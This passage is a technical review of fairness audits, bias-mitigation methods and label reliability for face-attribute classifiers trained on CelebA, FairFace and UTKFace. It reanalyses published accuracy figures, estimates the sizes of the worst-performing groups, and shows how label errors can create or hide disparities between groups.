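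*CIFA* measures mistakes across groups defined by both demographics and the conditions of the photograph. For example, a classifier might work well on older Black people in general but badly when the picture is dark and blurred. The researchers took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and trained them to classify gender on FairFace, UTKFace and CelebA.

The audit has four steps:

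1. Measure accuracy for each demographic group.
2. Measure accuracy for each condition, such as low brightness. For FairFace and UTKFace, the conditions are three levels each of brightness and sharpness. For CelebA, they come from its labels, such as blur, eyeglasses, hats, facial hair and make-up.
3. Measure accuracy for combinations of demographic groups and conditions.
4. Rank the combinations to find the worst one, ignoring those with fewer than *m* photographs.

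After that, the researchers retrain the network with a method meant to help the worst groups and repeat the audit with the same definitions.

The combined groups are defined by race, age, brightness, sharpness and accessories, as far as each dataset allows. They leave out gender, the label the classifier predicts. Each group therefore contains both women and men, so the worst-group results can't show how the classifier performs on Black women.

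The conditions alone made a large difference. The ResNet-50 was 92.8% accurate on FairFace overall but only 83.4% accurate on the least sharp photographs. If the researchers used the validation split, that group has about 3,650 photographs, so this is the audit's most reliable result. It also means that a gap between races could partly reflect the quality of their photographs. The accuracies for the worst combinations were much lower:

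| Dataset | ResNet-50, overall | ResNet-50, worst group | Transformer, overall | Transformer, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.78% | 71.74% | 93.04% | 71.43% |
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 65.91% | 93.67% | 74.19% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 91.43% | 98.73% | 90.57% |

*CIFA* never gives the value of *m*, and it doesn't name the worst groups or report their sizes. The percentages themselves offer a clue. The smallest group that can produce 71.74% has 46 photographs, 33 of them correctly labelled, which gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%. (A group of 92 with 66 correct labels would also fit.)

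Chance alone probably can't account for such a low score. FairFace's races, ages and levels of brightness and sharpness make 567 combinations. If each had 46 photographs and a true accuracy of 92.78%, the chance that any of them would score 71.74% or lower would be about 1%. But because this group scored lowest among many, its true accuracy is probably higher than its score. The audit doesn't mention leaving out children, so the worst group could consist of blurred pictures of toddlers, whose gender people can't reliably tell either.

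For CelebA, the lowest accuracy that the audit reports for a combined group is 91.43%, but this can't be the lowest of any group. The ResNet-50 was 89.31% accurate on blurry photographs. That figure is an average over all the smaller groups of blurry photographs, so at least one of them must have an accuracy of 89.31% or lower. Either the audit left blur out of its combinations, or its minimum group size excluded the groups with the lowest accuracy.

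### Whether retraining helped CIFA's worst groups

The researchers tried four methods and two combinations of them. Context augmentation randomly changes the brightness, colour and sharpness of training photographs. Balanced sampling shows the network rare groups more often, and a group-weighted loss makes mistakes on rare groups count for more. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss. The table shows the results for FairFace.

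| Training method | ResNet-50, overall | ResNet-50, worst group | Transformer, overall | Transformer, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.78% | 71.74% | 93.04% | 71.43% |
| Balanced sampling | 92.24% | 71.74% | 92.22% | 74.07% |
| Context augmentation | 92.70% | 74.29% | 93.12% | 77.42% |
| Augmentation and sampling | 92.72% | 68.57% | 92.67% | 72.73% |
| Sampling and weighted loss | 91.63% | 70.97% | 92.24% | 73.33% |
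| Group DRO | 89.96% | 70.97% | 92.05% | 74.19% |
| Group-weighted loss | 92.52% | 74.29% | 92.82% | 71.43% |

For the ResNet-50, the best result was a rise in the lowest group accuracy from 71.74% to 74.29%. The smallest group that gives 74.29% has 35 photographs, 26 of them labelled correctly, and the interval for its accuracy is 58% to 86%. If these sizes are right, a different group came last after retraining, and the improvement could consist of two more correct labels in the group of 46, which would need 35 instead of 33 to overtake the group of 35. The group of 35 would not have improved, since it must already have had at least 26 correct labels to avoid coming last the first time.

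The transformer's accuracy rose more with context augmentation, to 77.42%, but that figure is consistent with 24 correct labels out of 31, which gives an interval of 60% to 89%. The transformer's best result on CelebA was a rise from 90.57% to 92.45%, which is consistent with one more correct label out of 53 (49 instead of 48).

The intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty about these changes, because the researchers tested each network on the same photographs before and after. But a network that starts training from different random numbers will make somewhat different mistakes. The researchers used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much the worst group's accuracy varies between runs of the same method.

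The strongest evidence of a real improvement comes from UTKFace, where the group-weighted loss raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 65.91% to 74.19%. These figures are consistent with 29 of 44 and 23 of 31 correct labels, so the originally worst group must have gained at least four correct labels. Overall accuracy also rose slightly.

Group DRO is another case of levelling down. On FairFace, it narrowed the ResNet-50's gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 21.0 to 19.0 points, but only because overall accuracy fell more than worst-group accuracy did.

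No method was best for every dataset and network, and *CIFA* concludes that developers should repeat the audit after any attempt at mitigation. That is good advice. But with worst groups this small and only one run per method, the ranking of the methods would probably change even if they all worked equally well, so the changes don't show that each method suits different data.

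## Experiments that change the training data or the training method

CIFA tried each mitigation method only once, and the worst-performing groups had only a few dozen photographs each, so its results can't show whether one method works better than another. Other researchers have run larger experiments, some changing the photographs that a classifier learns from and others changing how it learns from them.

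### One network trained on four datasets

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained four ResNet-34 models to classify gender, one each on FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and LFWA+, a set of 13,000 newspaper photographs. They tested the models on 21,000 photographs from outside these datasets: 5,000 from tweets sent in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, 8,000 posted by news outlets, and 8,000 from a collection of protest pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent.

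| Subgroup | Trained on FairFace | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on LFWA+ | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 96.7 | 92.6 | 94.6 | 82.9 |
| White women | 95.4 | 86.4 | 68.0 | 95.8 |
| Black men | 95.8 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 81.9 |
| Black women | 91.7 | 79.5 | 43.2 | 91.9 |
| East Asian men | 87.3 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 65.3 |
| East Asian women | 93.9 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 93.9 |
| Southeast Asian men | 90.9 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 76.8 |
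| Southeast Asian women | 90.6 | 79.5 | 57.4 | 92.3 |
| Latino men | 97.7 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 84.3 |
| Latino women | 96.0 | 82.1 | 61.3 | 95.5 |
| Indian men | 96.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 86.6 |
| Indian women | 94.7 | 74.2 | 51.8 | 85.6 |
| Middle Eastern men | 99.1 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 92.4 |
| Middle Eastern women | 94.6 | 73.0 | 63.5 | 87.4 |

The FairFace model's accuracy ranges from 87.3% for East Asian men to 99.1% for Middle Eastern men, even though Kärkkäinen and Joo report a gap of less than one point between men and women overall. Race and gender also interact. If their effects simply added up, we would expect 95.2% for East Asian men, based on the results for white men, white women and East Asian women, instead of 87.3%.

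The number of training photographs doesn't explain this pattern. FairFace's training split has 6,146 photographs of East Asian men, about as many as of East Asian women or Black men. It has only 2,847 of Middle Eastern women, the fewest of the 14 subgroups, yet the model classified Middle Eastern women correctly 94.6% of the time. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because East Asian faces could be scarce in the test photographs.

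The CelebA model classified only 65.3% of East Asian men correctly. Averaged over the seven races, it was 91.8% accurate on women and 81.5% on men. Kärkkäinen and Joo attribute this gap to CelebA having more pictures of women. That can't be the whole explanation, because the CelebA classifier in the Multiaccuracy Boost experiment made far more mistakes on women than on men. The network, the face cropping or the test photographs must matter too.

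Kärkkäinen and Joo score each model by the logarithm of the ratio of its highest accuracy to its lowest. The scores are 0.055 for FairFace, 0.127 for UTKFace, 0.166 for CelebA and 0.359 for LFWA+. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but the scores match base 10. Differential fairness uses natural logarithms, which are 2.3 times as large, so the FairFace model would score 0.13. Of the four, only this model would meet the 80% rule, which has a limit of 0.223 on the natural-log scale.

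### Whether racial balance made the difference

Kärkkäinen and Joo argue that biased datasets are the main cause of biased models. They rule out training set size as a rival explanation, because a model trained on only 9,000 FairFace photographs did better on the outside photographs than the models trained on the other datasets, including CelebA, which has 200,000.

But the datasets differ in much more than race. The CelebA model classified only 82.9% of white men correctly, compared with 96.7% for the FairFace model. CelebA consists mostly of white celebrities, so a shortage of white men is unlikely to be the cause. A likelier reason is that training on red-carpet portraits prepares a model poorly for ordinary snapshots. FairFace also includes some faces from Twitter and online newspapers, the same kinds of source as most of the test photographs, although Kärkkäinen and Joo describe the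 test sources as completely different.

The CelebA model may also have been a weak baseline. It was 97.1% accurate on CelebA's own photographs, compared with 98.1% for the FairFace model. The CelebA-trained networks in the Multiaccuracy Boost and CIFA experiments were 98.4% and 98.9% accurate on CelebA. Kärkkäinen and Joo used the same learning rate for every dataset, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two models.

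Accuracy varied more with age than with race. Its standard deviation was 6.6 points across age groups and 3.0 across races for the FairFace model, and 18.0 and 4.6 for the CelebA model. Some of the variation across age groups must come from the difficulty of classifying young children.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on varied, ordinary photographs. To isolate the effect of racial balance, researchers would have to train on FairFace alone and vary only the mix of races.

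### How the training methods work

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where a photograph's loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Each group therefore affects the average in proportion to its size. Blond men are 0.85% of CelebA's training photographs, so a network that learns to tell blond hair from dark can perform poorly on them with little effect on the average loss.

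Group reweighting multiplies each photograph's loss by *n*/(*K* × *n_g*), where *n* is the number of photographs, *K* the number of groups and *n_g* the size of the photograph's group. When the groups are the four combinations of hair colour and gender, a photograph of a blond man counts 29 times as much as in ordinary training, and one of a dark-haired woman counts 0.57 times as much. Balanced sampling has the same effect on average.

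Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

min over *θ* of max over *g* of E[loss | group *g*],

where *θ* stands for the network's parameters. The program keeps a weight for each group. After every step, it multiplies the weight by e^(*η* × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to one. With *η* = 0.01, a group whose loss stays one unit above another's will double its relative weight in about 70 steps.

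Adversarial removal trains a second network, the adversary, to predict people's groups from the main network's internal description of a photograph. The main network learns to predict the label while making the adversary's predictions less accurate. If the adversary predicts gender and race separately, it can miss information about their combinations.

Constrained training sets a limit on the disparity, or adds a penalty to the loss:

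average loss + *λ* × disparity.

Small subgroups make that disparity hard to compute, because programs usually train on small random batches. Only about one in 16 random batches of 256 FairFace photographs would contain a Middle Eastern woman over 70. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, which uses differential fairness as the penalty, warns that estimates from such small batches may be unstable and recommends measuring the disparity on a larger, separate set of data.

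### Group DRO and the blond-hair task

Sagawa and colleagues introduced Group DRO with the blond-hair experiment, in which ordinary training reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. At first Group DRO didn't help, because a large network can memorise all its training photographs, including those of blond men. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so changing the groups' weights has little effect. Worst-group accuracy rose substantially once they discouraged memorising, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping the training early.

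Group DRO has done less well in later tests. It levelled down on FairFace in the CIFA experiments, and Tan and colleagues found the same when they compared it with carefully tuned ordinary training.

### NH-Fair: thirteen methods against a tuned baseline

Tan and colleagues call their benchmark NH-Fair, for "no harm". They ran 13 methods on seven image datasets, comparing two groups on each. The task was again to predict wavy hair on CelebA and race on FairFace, with men and women as the groups. The other datasets were UTKFace, Facet (another set of pictures of people), two sets of skin images, and Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds.

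The study stands out for its extensive tuning. Tan and colleagues allowed every method, including ordinary training, 100 to 200 trial settings per dataset, and the whole study took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. From the ordinary models, they picked the one that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. A mitigation method passed if it did better than this model for both groups. When several versions of a method passed, they chose the one with the smallest gap between the groups, which may have slightly lowered the methods' accuracy.

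The table shows the percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, for the gender classified less accurately and the gender classified more accurately. Each higher figure is the lower figure plus the reported gap.

| Training method | CelebA, lower | CelebA, higher | FairFace, lower | FairFace, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned | 83.8 | 90.5 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Random augmentation | 83.9 | 90.7 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
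| Resampling | 83.4 | 90.4 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 83.5 | 89.8 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Adversarial removal (LAFTR) | 83.7 | 90.6 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Penalty on the disparity (GapReg) | 83.2 | 89.1 | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| Separate classifier for each gender | 83.5 | 90.4 | 66.6 | 67.5 |

Only random augmentation passed on all seven datasets. It distorts the training photographs at random, for example by rotating or shifting them, and uses no information about groups. The gain for the worse-off gender was 1.4 points on FairFace and 0.1 points on CelebA, and the CelebA gain is less than the usual variation between runs.

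In Tan and colleagues' experiments, augmentation improved the models for every group, but the accuracy gap (or, for the skin images, the gap in a ranking score) widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-off group gained more. Tan and colleagues credit augmentation with consistent gains in parity, but these results don't support that claim for accuracy.

None of the fairness methods came close to that record. The best of them, FSCL, trains the network to represent photographs similarly when they have the same label but show different groups. It passed on four datasets. Group DRO passed on one and worsened results for both groups on five. Some methods did well on a single dataset. On Facet, for example, adversarial removal raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 64.3% to 68.6% and narrowed the gap.

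Success on validation data did not reliably predict success on test data. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on a balanced set, passed on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the test.

### How much of the gain is tuning

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns losses into changes in the network's parameters, mattered as much as the fairness methods did. With ordinary training on CelebA, the gap between men and women was 7.9 points with the optimiser Adam and 6.8 points with plain stochastic gradient descent. This 1.1-point difference is larger than the improvement any of the 13 methods made on the tuned baseline. The largest improvement was 0.9 points, from GapReg, which lowered accuracy for both genders.

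A study that trains its baseline with Adam and its new method with gradient descent could report an improvement that comes only from the change of optimizer. A larger network can have a similar effect. On FairFace, ordinary training with a ResNet-101 instead of a ResNet-18 raised the worse-off gender's accuracy to 68.3%, slightly more than augmentation did. On other datasets, larger networks did not reliably help the worse-off group.

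Tuning doesn't explain everything, because the result also depends on the measure. GapReg does poorly in the table, but on CelebA it cut the average difference between men and women in true positive and true negative rates from 18.1 points to 6.1. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for women and 1.5 for men. The penalty therefore improved equalized odds as intended, with a modest loss of accuracy, but it failed by the standard that neither gender should lose accuracy.

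The choice of groups can also explain why NH-Fair and the blond-hair result differ. Blond men are only 2% of the men in CelebA's training split. If a classifier gets 41.1% of them right, its mistakes on them lower men's overall accuracy by just 1.2 points. A method could correct all of those mistakes, introduce slightly more on dark-haired men, and look harmful in a comparison of men with women. Sagawa and colleagues counted blond men as a separate group, so the same change would appear in their results as a large improvement.

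Tan and colleagues offer the related explanation that misleading clues may be easier to remove than the subtler differences between demographic groups. Most of the methods they tested improved accuracy on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the species, much as gender is to hair colour. They advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to judge fairness.

### The same test for vision-language models

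Tan and colleagues also tried two methods for debiasing CLIP after training. FairerCLIP is designed to make the model's representations of images and text statistically independent of the protected attribute. SFID finds the features that depend on misleading clues and replaces their values.

| Model | CelebA, lower | CelebA, higher | FairFace, lower | FairFace, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.4 | 83.4 | 57.2 | 57.5 |
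| FairerCLIP | 67.3 | 82.9 | 56.4 | 57.3 |
| SFID | 66.4 | 80.1 | 51.6 | 54.0 |

Neither method helped the worse-off gender on either dataset. SFID narrowed the CelebA gap from 16.0 points to 13.7, but only because accuracy fell more for the better-off gender than for the worse-off one.

The study didn't apply debiasing to the larger models that answer questions in words, so it doesn't show whether mitigation would work on them. It does show that they can't replace a trained classifier on every task. When asked for the gender of UTKFace faces, the largest Gemma 3 model was right at least 96.9% of the time in both of the race groups compared, while the trained classifier was right 91.8% of the time in its worse group. But on CelebA's wavy hair label, the same Gemma model's accuracy was only 72.2% for the gender it did worse on, compared with 83.8% for the trained classifier. Whether hair is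 wavy is a matter of opinion, and the trained classifier had the advantage of learning how CelebA's annotators used the label.

NH-Fair compares only two groups at a time, so a method that passes its tests could still harm an overlapping group, such as Black women. Testing for such harm requires experiments on combinations of groups.

### APFEx: smiling, gender and hair colour

In *APFEx*, Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025) treat accuracy and fairness as separate goals that may conflict. At each step, their program searches for a change to the network that improves all the goals at once. If one goal lags, the program gives it more weight, and if progress stalls, it tries random weights. The fairness goal is to reduce the average difference in positive rates or true positive rates across all pairs of subgroups.

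One study trained smile classifiers on CelebA with gender and hair colour as protected attributes, and averaged the results over ten runs. M-MAMO is an earlier method that handles each attribute separately.

| Training method | Accuracy | Largest gap in positive rates | Largest gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9% | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| M-MAMO, both attributes | 84.2% | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
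| APFEx, combined subgroups | 84.9% | 2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| APFEx, first attribute only | 58.6% | 0.4 points | 0.0 points |

The result for combined subgroups is impressive if it holds up, since it removes most of both gaps while lowering accuracy by one point. But M-MAMO did almost as well. The two results may not be comparable, because Mondal and colleagues measure gaps between combined subgroups in some experiments and between single-attribute groups in others, and their tables use the same names for both kinds of gap.

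The last row shows a different problem, which is that accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. If about half of the faces are smiling, these figures are consistent with two runs working normally and eight giving every face the same label. A classifier that does the latter satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly, but it is useless for detecting smiles.

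Something similar probably happened on the tabular datasets, where Mondal and colleagues report eliminating bias completely. On COMPAS, the data about reoffending, two versions of APFEx have gaps of exactly zero and accuracies of 45.78% and 54.22%. These accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if one version always predicted reoffending and the other never did. The accuracies for heart disease, 42.43% and 57.57%, also add up to 100%. The CelebA results for combined subgroups are too accurate for this explanation, so they remain the best evidence for the method.

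### MIFair: a penalty on what predictions reveal

*MIFair* adds a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's subgroup:

*I* = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) ln[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

where *a* runs over the subgroups and *b* over the possible predictions. It is zero only if every subgroup gets each prediction at the same rate. In the example where all Black men and white women get the positive label and nobody else does, the mutual information is zero for race and for gender, but ln 2 = 0.69 for their combination. A penalty on the combination would therefore catch the unfairness.

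Like subgroup fairness, though, the measure gives small groups little weight. Women labelled "Chubby" make up 0.7% of CelebA's training photographs. If a classifier gave the positive label to 80% of them and 50% of everyone else, the mutual information would be only about 0.001. The program also estimates the mutual information from batches, and 16% of batches of 256 photographs would contain none of these women.

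The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA, aiming for demographic parity across the four subgroups formed by combining "Male" and "Chubby". When the model predicted smiling, strengthening the penalty shrank the gaps between subgroups. When it classified hair as blond, brown or black, the strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

Much of that loss probably comes from the goal of labeling men and women blond equally often, rather than from the method. Blond hair is much more common among women than men in CelebA, so even a classifier that could label every photograph correctly would have to mislabel about 9% of them to meet that goal.

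The researchers did not compare MIFair with any competing method on CelebA. On census data, they compared it with a method that penalises the sum of the subgroups' distances from the overall positive rate. At the strongest setting, each method did better on the measure it was trained to reduce. MIFair had slightly lower mutual information (0.0045 compared with 0.0054), while the other method had a much lower sum of distances (0.08 compared with 0.19). MIFair was far more accurate, at 78.8% compared with 60.2%.

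In another experiment on census data, they trained for equal accuracy across subgroups and succeeded, but the gaps in true positive rates grew.

### DRAF: training with more than a thousand subgroups

Four subgroups are few enough to penalise one by one. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRAF, a method for much longer lists of groups. Its list contains every subgroup above a minimum size, every single-attribute group, and every combination of two attributes. The experiments used tabular data and text, not faces.

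Training a separate adversary for each group would take too much computing time, so DRAF uses one adversary for all the groups. Each person gets a score of 1 for every group they belong to and −1 for every group they don't. The adversary learns weights for combining these scores into a sum, along with a function that estimates the sum as closely as possible from the classifier's predictions. The classifier learns to make accurate predictions that the adversary can't use to estimate the sum.

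The adversary could put all its weight on a single group, so its best result is at least as large as the largest difference for any one group. Reducing that result therefore limits the difference for every group on the list, at least in the training data.

Whether the protection holds for new people depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. The difference between the measured and the true disparity is roughly proportional to √((ln *M*)/*m*), where *M* is the number of groups on the list and *m* is the size of the smallest. Increasing the number of groups from 200 to 20,000 raises this difference by only 37%, while shrinking the smallest group from 100 people to 10 more than triples it.

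The hardest test was Communities and Crime, the dataset from the experiment by Kearns and colleagues. Its 18 protected attributes allow 262,144 subgroups, but only 1,180 contain at least one community. All but five of those hold 1% of the data or less, and the average subgroup has fewer than two communities. Kim, Lee and colleagues set the minimum subgroup size to 0.1% of the data, about two communities, which excluded little except subgroups with a single community.

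On this dataset, DRAF gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a penalty on single attributes, both for subgroups and for single-attribute groups. Its reported advantage over GerryFair, the software from Kearns and colleagues, was for single-attribute groups. On datasets with few tiny subgroups, the methods performed about equally well. In these experiments, leaving the single-attribute groups off the list could make the classifier less fair to them, even when it was fair to the subgroups.

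DRAF's largest advantage thus came with the most subgroups, which seems to contradict Maheshwari and colleagues. In their CelebA experiment, the best method's advantage over ordinary training for the worst group nearly vanished as the number of protected attributes rose from one to four. Much of the difference is probably due to how fairness was measured. Maheshwari and colleagues looked at the worst subgroup whatever its size, while the subgroup measure in the DRAF experiments multiplies each disparity by the subgroup's share of the data. With about 800 communities in the test, a subgroup of two communities can add at most 0.0025 to that measure, however badly the classifier treats it.

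Kim, Lee and colleagues sorted the subgroups by size. Results stayed fair for the large subgroups, and for the medium ones when the minimum size was suitable. No minimum they tried guaranteed fairness on new data for the small subgroups.

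## Re-labelling studies: how reliable the attribute and demographic labels are

The audits and training experiments count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the recorded label, and they usually sort people into groups by other recorded labels. Several researchers have tested those labels by having people or models relabel the same photographs.

### CelebA labelled a second time

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two annotators independently assign all 40 labels to 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA faces. The annotators agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they disagreed about half the time, as would be expected from random guessing.

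The researchers also looked for photographs that appear twice in CelebA. They used face recognition software to find likely matches, discarded near-duplicates by eye, and kept 5,068 pairs. Both copies should have the same labels, but the number of pairs with contradictory labels ranged from 10 for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose.

Raw counts of contradictions make rare traits look more reliable than they are. About 2.3% of CelebA's training faces have the label "Bald", so two annotators who each gave that label to 2.3% of faces at random would disagree on only 45 faces in 1,000. The last column of the table therefore divides the number of contradictions by the number that random labelling would produce, so 0 means perfectly consistent and 1 means no more consistent than random labelling.

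| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000 faces) | Duplicates contradicted (of 5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Wavy Hair | 299 | 441 | 0.194 |
| Chubby | 110 | 159 | 0.240 |
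| Pale Skin | 237 | 144 | 0.308 |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |

The mitigation experiments relied heavily on several of these labels. NH-Fair compared 13 methods on wavy hair and found that most of the differences were about a point or less, but two people disagree about wavy hair in 30% of photographs. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, suggest that inconsistent labels are one reason their classifiers scored 0.80 on wavy hair, compared with 0.96 on blond hair, where 1 is perfect.

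Annotators also disagree more often when attributes are combined. Maheshwari and colleagues built 16 subgroups from "Male", "Young", "Attractive" and "Pale Skin". If disagreements on the four labels are independent, two annotators would put a face in the same subgroup 39% of the time (0.977 × 0.831 × 0.623 × 0.763).

### Wrong labels among rare traits

For the 12 attributes that people can label consistently, Wu and colleagues estimated how often CelebA's labels are wrong. For each attribute, two people relabelled at least 500 photographs that CelebA marked as having it and at least 500 marked as lacking it, then settled their disagreements. They judged 43% of the "Bald" labels and 57% of the "Goatee" labels wrong, but under 1% of the negative labels for either attribute. Some errors come from cropping. The researchers counted 56% of the "Wearing Necklace" labels as wrong, but CelebA's annotators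 may have seen the full photographs, where a necklace can be visible even if the cropped face doesn't show it.

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, had earlier asked three people to check 50 positive and 50 negative examples of each attribute. According to Wu and colleagues, most of the errors found in that check were also among the positives. We would expect this for rare traits. If annotators mistake 1% of people with hair for bald, and only about 2% of the photographs are labelled bald, those mistakes make up over 40% of the "bald" faces.

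The same arithmetic applies to blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy in the best-known CelebA experiment. The training split has 1,387 of them and 66,874 other men. If annotators had mistaken one in 200 of those other men for blond, about a quarter of the "blond men" would have darker hair, and group reweighting would count each of those wrong labels 29 times as heavily as ordinary training does. Nobody has published the real figure, but the label is contested. In *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, Lu and Zhong (2024) had a model label 1,000 CelebA photographs and two reviewers check the labels that differed from CelebA's. The model's "Blond Hair" label differed on 130 photographs, and the reviewers sided with the model on 116 of them.

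Automated searches also find errors. Speth and Hand built an early tool for finding mislabelled CelebA photographs (*Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, 2019). *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) shows inconsistent labels for hats, beards and even eyeglasses.

### What happened when researchers corrected one label

Wu and colleagues chose to fully correct the "Mouth Slightly Open" labels. They estimated that 20.9% of the mouths labelled closed were open, and that 1.6% of those labelled open were closed. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures.) The correction raised the number of mouths labelled open from 97,942 to 127,932, so it changed at least 29% of the "closed" labels. That is well above the 20.9% estimate, perhaps because the researchers had by then written a detailed definition, which counts a mouth as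 open if it holds a straw or a cigarette.

They trained four networks on the original labels and four on the corrected ones. The table shows the range of accuracies.

| Labels used for training | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.95% to 94.16% | 85.17% to 85.98% |
| Corrected | 85.27% to 86.13% | 95.15% to 95.49% |

The best accuracy rose from 94.16% to 95.49%, but the two scores are based on different test labels. On the corrected test labels, which people assigned by hand, better training labels raised accuracy by about ten points. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a similar result for another network, where training on the corrected labels raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false positives, by 10.18%.

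Cleaning only the test labels lowers the measured accuracy, but it gives a better estimate of how often the network is right about mouths. Wu and colleagues call this counter-productive because of the lower score, although the network is no worse than before.

CelebA's original annotators must have applied some rule of their own fairly consistently, perhaps one that required a wider opening. Re-labelling changed about 15% of the original labels, and no network could match 94% of them if that many were wrong at random. Comparing duplicate images would not reveal this rule, since the two copies had different values for this label in only 178 pairs.

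### How label errors create a disparity, or hide one

Suppose a classifier gives the wrong answer for 3% of the people in each of two groups. The recorded labels are wrong for 2% of group A and 8% of group B, independently of the classifier's mistakes. With two possible answers, the classifier and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured error rate is

*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*q*,

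where *e* is the classifier's true error rate and *q* is the label error rate. This gives 4.9% for group A and 10.5% for group B. An auditor would report that the classifier makes more than twice as many mistakes on group B, when in fact it treats the groups equally. Roughly three quarters of the "mistakes" on group B are correct predictions.

CelebA's beard labels are probably wrong more often for men than for women. Wu and colleagues found that 39% of the faces labelled as bearded had no beard. Among the duplicate images in their study, 1,920 have that label and 4,488 have the label "Male". If nearly all the faces labelled as bearded are men's, about one in six photographs of men has a wrong beard label, and hardly any photographs of women do. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) describes a subtler dependence on gender, in which annotators seem to have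 judged some attributes partly by the person's perceived gender.

Three kinds of label error hide a real gap instead:

- **More errors in the group that the classifier treats better.** If the true error rates are 3% and 9%, and the labels are wrong for 8% and 2%, the measured rates are 10.5% and 10.6%.
- **Equal errors in both groups.** With 8% wrong labels everywhere, true rates of 3% and 9% become 10.5% and 15.6%. The gap shrinks only from 6 points to 5, but the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.
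- **Errors that the classifier has learned.** If it repeats the annotators' mistakes, they count as correct answers. The networks trained on the original mouth labels had a measured error rate of about 6% on those labels and about 14% on the corrected ones.

Training a classifier to be fair on unreliable labels can make it unfair on the true ones. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. A classifier forced to have equal true positive rates scores 50% in both groups on the given labels, but 50% and 67% on the true labels. The constraint also rules out a classifier that would have been right about everyone in the first group and just as accurate on the second.

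Label errors affect small groups more. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped labels at random in census, credit and text data. Calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest, whether they flipped training labels or test labels. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the larger group better than the smaller one. Real errors follow people's habits and aren't random, so the experiment is better evidence of small groups' sensitivity to label errors than of the size of the problem in CelebA.

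An auditor who can't re-label everything can still test how much label error would overturn a result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, whose test data record arrests rather than offences. They supposed that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but that police caught fewer of them. Under most assumptions about which offenders escaped arrest, the racial gaps were larger than the recorded ones, though at some levels of label error a gap could also reverse.

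Label errors are unlikely to explain the Gender Shades results. IBM's classifier misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, so about a third of the darker-skinned women's gender labels would have to be wrong to account for the gap. The 6.8-point gender gap on wavy hair is much less certain, because a difference of about eight points in label error between men and women could produce all of it.

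### How consistently datasets label race

FairFace's race labels are strangers' judgments based on a photograph, and other strangers might have judged differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared FairFace with three other face datasets that label race: BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. They reduced the labels in all four to Black, white, Asian and South Asian, trained a classifier on each dataset, and used the classifiers as stand-ins for the annotators.

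The FairFace classifier matched 85.7% of the labels on FairFace photographs it wasn't trained on, and an average of 81.0% on the other datasets. The other three classifiers matched only 64.1% to 74.8% of the FairFace labels.

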